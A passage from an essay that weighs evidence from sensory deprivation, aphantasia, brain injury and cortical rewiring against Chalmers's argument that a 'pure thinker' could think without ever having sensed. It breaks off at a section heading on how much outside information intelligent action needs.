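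The best evidence that blind people use their visual cortex comes from experiments that disrupt it. In one, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the number of errors blind people made in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer object that these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that processes touch from the reading hand, which would be strange if the visual cortex were merely helping with touch. They suggest that the pulses may have disrupted language instead, because such pulses also impaired blind people's processing of word meanings in a later experiment. This suggestion is awkward for them, because a role in language would be even more surprising for the visual cortex than a role in touch. Their better objection is that the effects of repeated pulses spread beyond where they are applied, so the pulses may have disrupted language areas elsewhere.

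Makin and Krakauer also cite children who were born with dense cataracts and had them removed as late as age 12. The children could see something immediately and were even susceptible to a common visual illusion. If another function had taken over their visual cortex, restoring its normal input should not have worked so well. However, some light may have reached their eyes before surgery and preserved their visual system.

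### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

In animals, experimenters can change the input to a sensory area directly. Researchers have done this in one-day-old ferrets by diverting nerve fibres from the eye to the part of the thalamus that normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets had grown up, their auditory cortex responded to light. It contained patches of cells that responded most strongly to edges at particular angles, as the visual cortex normally does, and the connections between its cells resembled those of the visual cortex.

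Von Melchner and colleagues (2000) then tested whether the ferrets could use this pathway. They used ferrets that had the rewiring on one side of the brain, and trained them to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. After the experimenters destroyed the usual visual relay on that side, the ferrets still gave the response they had learned for lights when shown a light. When the experimenters also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly lost this ability.

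Makin and Krakauer accept that the rewired cortex guided behaviour, but deny that this shows a new function. The ferrets had to detect a light and tell it from a sound, and the auditory cortex already detects signals. The task didn't require the cells that preferred particular angles, which are the best evidence of a new computation. The team that first rewired the ferrets had itself suggested that all primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. Makin and Krakauer add that nobody knows whether the surgery would work if it sent visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

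Researchers temporarily cooled parts of the cortex in three cats deafened at eight days old. Cooling an auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds left the deaf cats almost unable to locate things they saw on the side opposite the cooled area. It had no effect on the vision of hearing cats. Cooling a visual area abolished the ability in both groups, and cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect it. The sound-locating area seems to help locate things whichever sense supplies the information, while still depending on the visual cortex to process what the eyes detect. Even in hearing cats, some of its cells respond to sights, as Makin and Krakauer would expect.

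The dispute is partly about how different a function must be to count as new. A critic could accept all of Makin and Krakauer's evidence and still call it reorganisation when an area that mostly served hearing comes to serve sight. Makin and Krakauer insist that the dispute isn't only about wording, because other researchers have claimed that areas of the human cortex can take on almost any function at birth. The evidence from ferrets and cats falls well short of showing that. But it suggests that some "sensory" areas do work that isn't tied to one sense, so when a sense is missing, the cortex that usually serves it need not be idle.

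### Deafness and the lack of early language

Deaf children who grow up among fluent signers learn a full language at the usual age, but those whose hearing families don't sign may have very little language for years. If deaf people do worse than hearing people on some test of thinking, the cause may therefore be a lack of early language rather than deafness itself.

Researchers could separate the two by studying deaf people in Nicaragua, who had no shared sign language until new schools brought deaf children together in the late 1970s. The pupils began to create one, and younger children learned it from them and made it richer. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), the psychologists Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared adults who had learned the early form of the language with younger signers who had learned a later form. Their task needed little language but required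 participants to understand that someone can act on a false belief, for example by looking for an object where it used to be.

The older signers rarely used signs for mental states, such as thinking and knowing, and did badly on the task. Over the next two years, some of them learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false beliefs improved too. Everyone in the study was deaf, so deafness can't explain why some did better than others. A lack of social experience probably doesn't explain it either, because the older signers had more experience with people. The groups were small, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how their families and schools treated them. But these childhood differences would not easily explain why the same adults improved later.

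The task tests only one ability, so it doesn't show that the older signers were generally less intelligent. But the improvement suggests that getting the right information can matter more to a developing mind than which sense delivers it, since sign language reaches the brain through the eyes and speech through the ears.

### Helen Keller

The American writer Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness when she was 19 months old. She kept touch, smell, taste and the sense of her own body, although people often cite her as an example of a mind that flourished without senses. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, taught her language by spelling words into her hand, and Keller later read Braille. She took in enough information through touch to earn a university degree and write books.

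Helen Keller could also see and hear until she was nineteen months old, which may have given her mind a start that someone born deafblind would lack. Her life is good evidence that an adult can think and write at a high level without seeing or hearing, but very weak evidence about a mind with no senses at all.

Keller wrote in *The World I Live In* (1908) that before her teacher came, she did not know that she existed. This fits the Nicaraguan evidence that language can change how people think about minds. But she was describing her early childhood some twenty years later, in words she didn't have at the time, so her account is weak evidence of what she could think before she learned language.

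### People who cannot picture things

The nineteenth-century psychologist Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table and rate how bright, clear and colourful the image was. According to *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes*, some of them said they could not picture it at all. Researchers now use the term aphantasia for a lifelong absence or near-absence of voluntary imagery.

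People with aphantasia, who lack conscious mental images, can still think. This contradicts Aristotle's claim that the soul never thinks without an image, if he meant a conscious one. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* compared 15 people with aphantasia and 16 people without it, matched for age, education and scores on a short intelligence test. Because the researchers matched the groups on these scores, the study can't show whether aphantasia affects average intelligence. But it does show that people who lack imagery can score as well as people who have it.

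People with aphantasia differ most clearly from others in their memory for personal events. They recalled fewer visual details of their own past, and were less confident and less emotional about what they did recall. According to *Missing images*, their memories also contain less information about times and places, so the deficit is not only visual. Conscious imagery might help people rebuild a past event, or some other difference in the brain might weaken both imagery and memory.

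Physical measurements suggest that aphantasia is a difference in mental imagery itself, not just in how people describe it. When most people imagine something bright, their pupils narrow slightly, as they would in real light. This response is weaker in people with aphantasia, and imagining something also has less influence on what they see immediately afterwards.

*Working memory signals in early visual cortex* reports an experiment in which people with strong or weak mental imagery had to remember images for a short time. The weak imagers included people with no imagery at all. The experimenters could reconstruct what each person was remembering from activity in the early visual cortex, the first cortical areas to process signals from the eyes, and they could do this equally well for both groups. The reconstructions were also better when a person remembered the image more precisely. This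 suggests that the activity might help with the task, but it doesn't show on its own whether the brain relies on that activity.

Whether this counts as unconscious imagery depends on how one defines imagery. Nanay's definition doesn't require an experience, so people with aphantasia may have mental images that never become conscious. Someone who thinks an image has to be experienced would say that people with aphantasia have none, and that their visual cortex stores the information in some other way.

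The two descriptions might still lead to different predictions. If people with aphantasia had ordinary imagery without the experience, their visual cortex activity should look the same as other people's. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* cites work by Meng and colleagues, who found imagery-related activity in the primary visual cortex of people with aphantasia, but this activity contained less sensory information or represented it in an altered form. This suggests that the difference is more than a missing experience. The same review cites Bartolomeo and colleagues, who argue that the left fusiform gyrus matters more for imagery than the early visual cortex does.

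*Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* proposes that even people with vivid imagery use the early visual cortex mainly when they need fine detail. In an experiment it describes, people imagined someone walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. When asked about details such as the colour of the ball or the person's clothes, most said they hadn't imagined the majority of them. If ordinary images can be this sparse, a scan of the early visual cortex can't reliably show whether someone is forming a mental image.

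Aphantasia is therefore good evidence that thought doesn't need conscious visual images, but much weaker evidence that thought doesn't need sense-like representations. It doesn't show whether a mind needs sensing to develop, because people with aphantasia can see.

### Missing parts of the cortex

Some people develop well without large parts of the cortex. Makin and Krakauer discuss a person born without a left temporal lobe, which in most people contains an important part of the language network. In this person, the matching areas of the right hemisphere processed language instead. Makin and Krakauer argue that these areas need not have acquired a new function, because in most people they already respond to language, though less strongly than the areas on the left.

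Some children who had a stroke around the time of birth develop normal language, but most have lifelong disabilities. Damage to the right hemisphere can also hold back language, which supports the view that both hemispheres normally contribute to it. People can evidently do without particular areas of the cortex if other suitable areas remain, but these cases are not evidence that a person could be intelligent without any cortex.

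Children with hydranencephaly have little cerebral cortex because fluid replaced most of their cerebral hemispheres before birth. The brainstem is usually intact. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker drew on reports from the families of such children and on a week he spent with several of them. The children were awake and responsive. They smiled and laughed, cried or arched their backs when upset, and reacted differently to familiar people and strangers. Some had favourite toys or pieces of music. Merker concluded that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness without the cortex.

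The behaviour could have other explanations. Parents know their children well but may read more into a smile than a stranger would, and some smiles and cries could be reflexes. Many of the children also had remnants of cortex, which might have contributed. Still, a lasting preference for a particular person or tune is harder to explain as a reflex than a single smile.

Even if Merker is right that these children are aware, they aren't a counterexample to the claim that intelligence needs a cortex. They have severe disabilities and depend on others for nearly everything. Recognising a parent requires some learning, but it falls far short of achieving goals in many different settings. Their limited intelligence isn't evidence that they lack awareness. Their disabilities are consistent with the idea that humans need a cortex to become intelligent, though whatever destroyed the cortex may have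 harmed other parts of the brain too. Crows and octopuses are still counterexamples to the claim that animals in general need one.

### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Surgeons sometimes treat children with severe epilepsy by disconnecting the diseased part of the cortex, which can be an entire hemisphere. In this operation, called hemispherotomy, they leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply but cut its connections to the rest of the brain. The isolated cortex receives no information from the outside world, except some smell signals in certain patients, and it can't control the body. The child remains conscious because of the other hemisphere.

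Two earlier studies used fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and found that the isolated hemisphere kept many of its usual networks. These included the default mode network, which is active when people daydream. The second study raised the possibility of an "island of awareness", a piece of cortex that has experiences, such as dreams, that nobody outside can detect. But such networks can persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in comas, so they are weak evidence of experience.

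In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) analysed scalp EEG recordings from ten awake children. Surgeons disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. Each child had one recording in the year before surgery and another between about seven months and three years after it. The researchers excluded stretches with epileptic activity so that they could compare the normal background activity.

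After surgery, large slow waves of fewer than two cycles per second appeared over the isolated cortex. Colombo and colleagues also measured the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the signal's strength falls from slow frequencies to fast ones. It falls more steeply when people are deeply asleep or anaesthetised than when they are awake. In all ten children it became steeper over the isolated cortex after surgery. They compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and asleep. The isolated cortex matched the deeper stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements), while the connected hemisphere matched wakefulness.

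The isolated cortex's activity resembled sleep, but its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of normal sleep, and it lacked sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that originate in the thalamus. Colombo and colleagues think cortex may produce these slow waves by default when it is disconnected from deeper structures.

The researchers provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. However, people woken from slow-wave sleep sometimes report dreams, and people with the genetic condition Angelman syndrome are conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes might also miss small regions that are more active. The diseased hemisphere already showed somewhat slower activity than the healthy one before surgery, so disconnection may not fully explain its later state.

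Recordings like these can provide evidence about awareness, but hardly any about intelligence. An isolated hemisphere can't act, so it can't achieve goals in any environment and has no intelligence by Legg and Hutter's definition, whatever happens inside it. It might in principle still think, in Chalmers's sense of making judgements. If researchers detected such thoughts, that would be evidence that thinking can continue without current sensory input, but not that it can begin without any, because the hemisphere developed in a child who could sense the world.

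The slow waves don't show that thinking needs input either, because the surgery also deprives the isolated hemisphere of signals from the brainstem and thalamus that normally help keep the cortex awake. Colombo and colleagues think the loss of these signals is the main cause of the slow waves, since the healthy hemisphere stayed awake despite losing its connections to the other hemisphere. To test whether a cortex can think without information from the senses, researchers would need to block that information but preserve the signals that keep the cortex awake.

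## Whether thinking requires ever having sensed

Nobody knows of a person who never had any senses, so philosophers arguing about whether such a thinker is possible have no actual case to examine.

### The thesis and its two forms

As Chalmers states it, the sense-thought thesis is that, necessarily, anyone who thinks at a time *t* was able to sense at *t* or earlier. "Necessarily" extends the claim to every possible thinker, so one possible exception would refute it, even if no such being ever exists.

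The past-directed form of the claim requires a thinker to have had the ability to sense at some time, whether or not they used it. It allows someone who has lost every sense to go on thinking, and a person with working eyes who had always lived in the dark would satisfy it. The present-directed form requires the thinker to have senses or what Chalmers calls quasi-sensory capacities at the time of the thought. Quasi-sensory capacities, such as visual imagery, usually come from the senses but can outlast them.

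The two forms have different consequences in a kind of case that the philosopher Peter Unger discussed in 1966. Suppose a woman has lost all her senses but still thinks and pictures things, and an exact duplicate of her comes into existence by chance. The duplicate has never been able to sense. The past-directed form implies that the duplicate can't be thinking, even though everything inside her matches the original. The present-directed form doesn't imply this, because the duplicate can picture things too. Some philosophers would accept that the duplicate doesn't think, because they believe thoughts depend on past contact with the world. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to prefer the present-directed form. Chalmers wants to refute both forms, so his pure thinker lacks imagery as well as senses.

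Aristotle's remark about images is closest to the present-directed form of the thesis. Hume's claim about impressions and Aquinas's claim that whatever is in the intellect was previously in the senses are about earlier sensing. These remarks imply the thesis only with further assumptions. Hume's, for example, implies it only if all thinking uses ideas and the impressions those ideas derive from come through the senses.

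Descartes and Plato both rejected the thesis that thinking requires ever having sensed. Plato held that we can think about the forms, his timeless objects of knowledge, before we have senses or a body. Kant's line "Thoughts without content are empty" seems to support the thesis if content has to come from the senses, but Chalmers describes Kant's final views as complicated.

Aristotle and Aquinas held only that human thinking requires having sensed. In the slides for *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), the lecture behind his article, Chalmers adds that Berkeley made an exception for God, and Reid for souls or angels. The claim that every thinker must have sensed therefore has less support in the history of philosophy than the famous quotations suggest. These philosophers may have had religious reasons for their exceptions, but they evidently saw no contradiction in a thinker without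 senses.

### The floating man

In the eleventh century the philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) described a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in empty space. A covering keeps him from seeing, he feels no current of air, and his limbs are spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna had no doubt that this man would affirm his own existence, while affirming nothing about his limbs or any external object.

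On a common reading, Avicenna meant his flying man example to show that the self is distinct from the body. The medieval philosopher Matthew of Aquasparta used it to argue that self-consciousness doesn't require sensory knowledge. His version bears more directly on whether thinking requires ever having sensed, because it concerns what a mind can do rather than what it is made of.

But the floating man isn't a pure thinker, because he has senses that he isn't using. If someone uncovered his eyes, he would see. He might also feel his heartbeat or the position of his limbs, and he might be able to picture things. His case is therefore compatible with both forms of the thesis. If Avicenna is right about him, his case shows only that a thinker need never have *used* sight or touch.

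Chalmers mentions extending the example by arguing that thinking can't depend on an ability the thinker never exercises. This principle is doubtful, because the same nerve tissue might support both seeing and some part of thinking. A man without the ability to see might then also be unable to think, even if he never opened his eyes. Avicenna's confidence about what the man would affirm is also questionable, because readers who imagine being the man bring a lifetime of sensing that he lacks.

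The philosopher Uriah Kriegel gives a closer, modern example in Zoe, an imagined mathematical genius who has no sensory experience, pleasure, pain or emotions. But Zoe still processes sensory information and had sensory experiences in the past, so she also satisfies the thesis.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers removes the senses altogether, along with imagery. His argument has three premises:

1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least at first sight.
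2. Whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible, unless there is a defeater: a reason to think either that it isn't really conceivable or that conceivability is misleading in this case.
3. No known defeater succeeds.

It follows that pure thinkers are possible and that the unrestricted thesis is false.

Chalmers suggests that future technology might let a person develop some ability to think without any senses, though he adds that doing this would probably be cruel. His main example of a pure thinker is a machine. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake*, an AI system gradually wakes up and starts to think without having senses. It may hear voices in its head, which would count as imagery, so Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a similar system without the voices.

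To keep the example simple, Chalmers has the system start with arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and later proves that there are infinitely many primes. The standard proof takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. No step depends on how anything looks, sounds or feels. Chalmers avoids geometry because it may draw on spatial perception.

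Someone who believes that symbols mean nothing until perception connects them to the world will say that this machine rearranges symbols and never judges anything. On that view, Chalmers has conceived of a machine that only resembles a thinker. His argument doesn't rule this out at the start, but it puts the burden on the critic to explain why a description that seems coherent is incoherent.

### From conceivable to possible

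People can conceive of things that turn out to be impossible. Before chemists knew what water was, someone could have imagined water without hydrogen. If being H₂O is what makes something water, such water is impossible. Chalmers's principle allows for this, because the chemists' discovery is a defeater.

A more general worry is that some impossibilities might have no explanation that anyone could discover by reasoning. In *The Bat and the Ghost*, Aviles-Meza (2025) argues that the best-known arguments for a gap between consciousness and the brain depend on the opposite assumption, that necessary connections must be intelligible unless they follow from definitions or discovered essences, such as that of water. He calls this assumption a rationalist doctrine and says he doesn't know whether it is true of consciousness.

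A defender of the sense-thought thesis could borrow this idea and propose that thinking requires sensing, as an unexplained necessity. A pure thinker could then be perfectly conceivable and still impossible. This weakens Chalmers's inference but gives no reason to believe that thinking requires sensing.

Chalmers has long used conceivability to argue, much more controversially, that consciousness isn't physical, and his *Strong necessities and the mind–body problem* (2013) answers several critics of that argument. Materialists who reject it needn't reject the argument that a pure thinker is possible, because a pure thinker could be an entirely physical machine.

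People who believe in pure thinkers, which think without ever having sensed anything, may not need to rely on conceivability. Aviles-Meza considers it plausible that thinking is computation. If it is, a machine that performs the right computation thinks, and a computation such as the search for a proof can run on a machine with no sensors. This argument relies on a particular theory of thought instead of a general principle about possibility. Many philosophers reject the theory, but those who accept it have a more direct reason to believe in pure thinkers.

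### Would it only resemble a thinker?

The example of water suggests what Chalmers considers the most important kind of defeater. Suppose scientists found that all human thinking involves some underlying state, T, and that T requires the ability to sense. They might then identify thinking with T, as chemists identified water with H₂O. In that case, a machine without T could meet every requirement of the ordinary concept of thinking and still not be thinking. Chalmers calls what it would be doing "schminking".

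He gives two replies. One is that the concept of thinking isn't so closely tied to humans. If Martians reasoned, judged and wondered in a very different way from us, he would say they think. The other is that schminking would be as good as thinking for most purposes, so a machine that schminked would be on a par with a person who thinks.

The appeal to Martians is the more important reply, because the thesis is about thinking, not about things as good as thinking. People seem to apply "thinking" according to what a mind does rather than what it is made of, much as they apply "wing" to the wings of both birds and bats. If so, the comparison with water fails. But this is a judgement about how to extend a word to unfamiliar cases, and someone who uses the word more narrowly isn't making an obvious mistake.

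It would also be hard to find evidence that T is essential. Every thinker that scientists have studied closely may have had senses, so they could all share T because they are animals, not because thought requires it. Edinger's followers had a similar problem when they treated the mammalian neocortex as essential to intelligence. Chalmers allows that researchers might still discover a deep connection between sensing and thought, at least in humans, but he sees no convincing candidate now.

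### Concept empiricism

Several theories of mind might connect thinking to having sensed. Each has a weak form, which applies to some thoughts, and a strong form, which applies to all of them.

Weak concept empiricism is the view that sensory experience or sensory representation is part of some concepts, which is widely accepted for a concept like red. Strong concept empiricism is the view that this is true of every concept, including the concept of two. If so, a being without senses or imagery would have no concepts and couldn't think. Chalmers names the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz as defenders of the strong view, at least about humans.

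On a view like theirs, someone who thinks about dogs partly re-creates the states involved in seeing, hearing or stroking one. In *Neo-Empiricism*, the philosopher Machery criticises this view but acknowledges growing evidence that at first sight supports it. People seem to use their perceptual systems in many tasks that researchers had attributed to amodal representations, which aren't tied to any sense. In a comment on the same page, the psychologist Allan Paivio reports that by 1983 he had collected over 60 findings that fit his multimodal theory but not theories with a single abstract code.

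Abstract concepts are harder for empiricists to explain, but the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf sets out some options in another comment. Someone who thinks "it is raining or snowing" might have a thought of rain and a thought of snow that interact in a certain way, with no separate representation of "or". People might represent numbers as images of numerals or positions on a mental line, and democracy as an image of polling booths or just the word "democracy". Empiricists can add that a representation may refer to whatever it carries information about, so an image of a polling booth doesn't have to look like democracy to represent it.

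Weiskopf objects that these empiricist proposals often show only how abstract concepts *could* be perceptual, without evidence that people actually think this way. Machery adds that the suggested images are too vague. An image of a polling booth could represent voting, elections or citizenship as easily as democracy. The word "democracy" doesn't solve the problem either, because a sound could stand for anything. A thinker might represent democracy as the thing *called* "democracy", but being called something is another abstract concept that the empiricist would have to explain.

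Machery also argues that psychologists have too often chosen tasks that people may do best by using perceptual representations. Most people asked how many windows their home has would probably picture it and count, but this tells us little about how they think about justice or prime numbers. He also thinks that only particular models make predictions, not either family of theories as a whole, so a result that counts against one amodal model may fit another.

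Machery's main counterexample is numbers. People can estimate how many things there are, and the same brain mechanism seems to do this for sights and sounds, so its representations may be amodal. Prinz distinguishes amodal representations from multimodal ones, which draw on several senses but still count as perceptual. However, he also holds that a representation is perceptual only if it belongs to a perceptual system. Machery suspects that multimodal representations fail this test, because the brain areas that respond to several senses seem to lie outside those systems. A defender of Prinz could reply that people perceive how many things are in front of them, so the number mechanism might itself be a perceptual system. The evidence about numbers is therefore strong against the view that each concept is tied to one sense, but weaker against a broader empiricism.

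Chalmers says that strong concept empiricism has not won wide acceptance, and that the current consensus gives both modal and amodal representations a central role. But Machery (2016), in *The amodal brain and the offloading hypothesis*, described a "neo-empiricist consensus" that had formed over the previous 15 years. Machery rejected that consensus, arguing that concepts are amodal and reinterpreting the evidence behind it. Since expert opinion has not always favoured Chalmers's position, it is a weaker reason to reject the strong view than the objections themselves.

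The outcome of this debate has little bearing on the unrestricted thesis, though. Barsalou and Prinz are trying to explain human concepts, and Barsalou allows that AI systems might have amodal ones. Even if every human concept turned out to be perceptual, it would take a further argument to show that nothing could think in any other way.

### Externalism

Externalists hold that what a person thinks can depend on the world outside their head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. When a person on Earth and a physical duplicate on Twin Earth both say "water", one is thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Since the two are physically identical, the difference must come from their surroundings.

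This supports weak externalism, the claim that some thoughts depend partly on the thinker's relations to the environment. Strong externalism is the claim that all thoughts do. If strong externalism is true, Chalmers's isolated machine can't think even about arithmetic. But it is hard to construct a Twin Earth case for "two" or "plus", because the chemical makeup of the water doesn't seem to affect what those words mean.

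The philosopher Tyler Burge extended externalism to a much wider range of concepts. A person who only partly understands a word can still use it to think about the right thing by deferring to people who understand it better. This could happen with any concept, even "two". But although a person can have the concept of two through a link to other people, Burge's argument doesn't show that everyone must. It wouldn't apply to someone who understood the number without relying on anyone else.

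A strong externalist can still ask what makes a state inside an isolated machine a thought about the number two, rather than about something else or nothing. To answer, Chalmers needs an account of meaning that doesn't depend on the thinker's connections to the outside world. He favours one on which logical and mathematical concepts get their content largely from their role in the thinker's reasoning. A state would then count as the concept of two because of how the system uses it to count, add and infer. His argument is a good objection to the standard arguments for strong externalism, but the article doesn't defend this account of meaning, which is an important part of his own position.

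### Tools, bodies and actions

According to the weak extended mind thesis, some thinking takes place partly in tools. If a man with a failing memory relies on a notebook as other people rely on their memories, the notebook may be part of his mind. The strong thesis is that all thinking consists partly of active connections to the environment. If so, a machine with no connection to anything could not think.

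Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for the extended mind by reasoning that if a process inside the head counts as thinking, a similar process outside it should too. Their argument therefore assumes that some thinking doesn't extend into tools, so it can't prove that all thinking does.

Weak versions of the embodied mind thesis hold that bodily processes are part of some thinking, and weak versions of the enactive mind thesis hold that motor action is. The strong versions extend these claims to all thinking. Chalmers relies here mostly on recent reviews that find the weak versions much more plausible. He grants that arithmetic may require mental action, such as carrying out the steps of a sum, but doubts that it requires the ability to move a body.

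A supporter of the enactive view might reply that mental addition is finger counting that has moved inside the head. Children may well learn it this way, but that only explains how the ability begins in humans. The strong thesis requires motor action to be part of every later calculation, in any thinker. A machine could also start with the ability to add, without having learned it.

In all five cases, the weak theories are plausible but leave room for a pure thinker, while the strong ones would exclude it but lack good support. Chalmers calls his own arguments quick and far from conclusive. The division into weak and strong theories also misses an intermediate position. Someone could accept that the concept of two has no sensory part, but claim that nobody can have it without also having some concepts that do. Sensing would then be required for thinking at all, even though some thoughts would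 have no sensory part. Kant's remark about empty thoughts might suggest something similar.

This seems the most promising position for a defender of the thesis, because evidence that mathematical concepts are amodal doesn't count against it. People born blind don't count against it either, because although they understand a good deal about colour, they have other senses. But the defender would still have to explain why an abstract concept needs sensory ones alongside it. It isn't enough that children learn numbers by counting things they can see or touch, because that is again a fact about how humans learn.

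### Thinking without sensory experience

Chalmers imagines pure thinkers as conscious beings that experience thinking and reasoning, but nothing like colour or pain. Whether such experience is possible is a separate dispute. Turner (2020), in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, divides it into four positions. Some philosophers deny that thinking feels like anything. Others say that it does, but that the feeling consists entirely of things like inner speech and mental pictures. What Turner calls weak primitivism holds that thinking has a feeling of its own, but that this feeling can't occur without sensory experience. Strong primitivism holds that it can, and a conscious pure thinker is possible only if strong primitivism is true.

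A common argument for a distinctive experience of thought compares two people who hear the same English sentence, only one of whom knows English. The sounds are the same, yet their experiences seem to differ. But the philosopher Joseph Levine points out that this could be because understanding changes how the sounds appear. In that case the experience of thinking would still depend on something sensory, as weak primitivists believe.

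Turner looks for better support in meditation. Some practitioners report a state of pure consciousness in which all objects of awareness, including sensations, disappear. But a state with no content is hardly a thought. Turner discusses this objection and suggests that a meditator might instead be aware of a single thought and nothing else. This would be closer to what Chalmers has in mind, though such reports are hard to check. Meditators also have working senses and a lifetime of experience, so even an accurate report would not show what a mind that had never sensed could experience.

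*Why all conscious thinking is sensory based* defends the opposite view, but it denies that every component of conscious thought needs a sensory origin, so it allows for innate structure in the mind. It also concerns only conscious thinking. Chalmers notes that even if all conscious experience were sensory, pure thinkers could exist if a being with no experience could think. The claim that all experience is sensory therefore supports the sense-thought thesis only if thought also requires consciousness.

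### What a pure thinker could think about

The philosopher Catherine Wilson, writing about Descartes's immortal souls, expects that a mind without a body would be "almost nothing", capable at most of imageless thought and intellectual memory. Chalmers agrees that a pure thinker probably wouldn't have much fun, but he thinks it could have a wide range of thoughts.

Besides arithmetic, it could think about logic, using concepts such as "and", "exists" and "therefore". It could think "I think, therefore I am". It could also have general concepts such as object, property, part, cause, law, chance and truth, none of which has an obvious sensory component. With these it could form hypotheses about the world outside itself, such as that another thinker exists, that something causes its thoughts, or that certain quantities are related by laws.

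A pure thinker could justify more of its thoughts if it could observe its own mind. It could then notice patterns in its thoughts and look for the best explanation of them. If it found that long proofs always took it longer than short ones, it might infer that something limits how fast it can work. Chalmers suggests that it could even develop a small empirical science of its own thinking. Without introspection, it could prove theorems but would have little evidence for anything that might have been otherwise.

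Someone might object that introspection is itself an inward sense, so a being that has it isn't a pure thinker. Chalmers can reply with the case of a thinker without introspection, which he argues could still have the concepts "I" and "think" and would lack only the evidence that it thinks. This is less convincing than the arithmetic example, because it isn't clear how a being that had never noticed a thought could know what thinking is. But the arithmetic example is enough on its own to refute the thesis.

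Chalmers is more doubtful about concepts that seem to come from perceiving or acting. He compares the pure thinker to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black and white room. She can reason about red without fully having the concept. A pure thinker would have the same limitation in many more areas:

| Subject | What a pure thinker might grasp | What it would probably lack |
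|---|---|---|
| Colour | How the colours relate to one another | The concept of red that comes from seeing it |
| Space | A mathematical description | Space as people perceive it |
| Bodily action | A theory of how walking works | A practical grasp of walking or dancing |
| Particular people and things | A description that fits one of them | The ability to think "that one" about something it perceives |

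Time is a borderline case. In the lecture slides, Chalmers lists "now" and "before" among the concepts a pure thinker could plausibly have, but in the later article he calls space and time difficult. He still suggests there that a pure thinker might get the idea of time by noticing one thought follow another.

A pure thinker cannot perceive an object and think of it as "that", which is a serious limitation. A person can point at a stranger and think about exactly that person while knowing almost nothing about them. A pure thinker has to rely on descriptions, and it cannot check whether a description fits one thing, several or none. If it could introspect, it could at least think "this thought", and from there "whatever is causing this thought".

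### Newman's objection

Chalmers concludes that pure thinkers would be largely structuralist thinkers, except when thinking about minds. They could form hypotheses about how things are related without knowing what those things are like. Bertrand Russell held a similar view about people. According to Demopoulos and Friedman, the central claim of his *The Analysis of Matter* is that our knowledge of the external world is purely structural.

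In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that purely structural knowledge would amount to almost nothing. Suppose a pure thinker hypothesizes that there are three things and some relation that puts them in order. Any three things make this true. Given a cup, a river and a shoe, let *R* be the relation that holds from the cup to the river, from the river to the shoe and from the cup to the shoe, and in no other case. *R* puts the three in order, and a relation like it can be defined for any other three things.

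The same trick works for any structure. Suppose the hypothesis describes a set of objects *D* with a relation *S* between them, and let *A* be any set of real things with the same number of members. Pair each object *x* in *D* with a different thing *f*(*x*) in *A*, until every member of both sets has a partner. Now define a relation *R* on *A* by the following rule:

*R* holds from *f*(*x*) to *f*(*y*) exactly when *S* holds from *x* to *y*.

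Whatever the things in *A* are, they now have the structure that the hypothesis describes. As *Is Structure Not Enough* explains, the existence of such relations follows from logic and the number of things, so only that number is left to discover by observation. A pure thinker that believed it had a detailed theory of the universe might only have a theory about how many things there are.

An obvious reply is that a relation like *R* is artificial. Listing cups with rivers doesn't make the cups affect the rivers. Newman thought that to exclude such relations, a structuralist would have to call some relations important and others trivial, which he considered hard to defend. But Chalmers's pure thinker has the concepts of cause and law, so it can suppose that one thing *causes* another or that two quantities are *lawfully* related. An arbitrary list of pairs won't make either hypothesis true,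 so causal concepts add content that the bare structure lacks.

This reply works only if the pure thinker's concept of cause isn't itself purely structural. If "cause" means only "some relation that fits the following pattern", Newman can find an artificial relation that fits, and the problem returns. Chalmers counts causal concepts as structural, but he uses "structural" more broadly than Newman did, and he thinks such concepts get their content largely from their role in reasoning. This leaves the question of whether that role is enough to pick out causation rather than another relation with the same pattern, which is the same question the strong externalist raised about the number two.

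Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell's view. On the first, a structural theory is only the claim that there are relations that fit a pattern, and Newman is right that we can learn from it only how many things there are. On the second, a person knows the structure of the relations between objects without knowing which objects they are. This knowledge is far from trivial, since someone who knew how every station on a railway was connected would know a lot about the railway, even without knowing where any station was or what it looked like.

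A pure thinker can have this more substantial kind of knowledge only if its hypotheses are about actual relations in the world, and it can't pick those out by perceiving them. Its best starting point is its own mind. If it can think "this thought" and has a real grasp of causation, it can suppose that something is causing this thought, then ask what causes that, and so build up a theory of a particular world. It needs introspection to start this process and an independent grasp of causation to get beyond its own thoughts. Even without them, it could prove that there are infinitely many primes, because that proof makes no claim about what exists outside the thinker.

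## How much outside information intelligent action needs

Acting well usually requires information about the world, even if a pure thinker can prove theorems without any. The best action usually depends on the current situation, and an agent that can't find out what that is has to guess.

### Eight boxes

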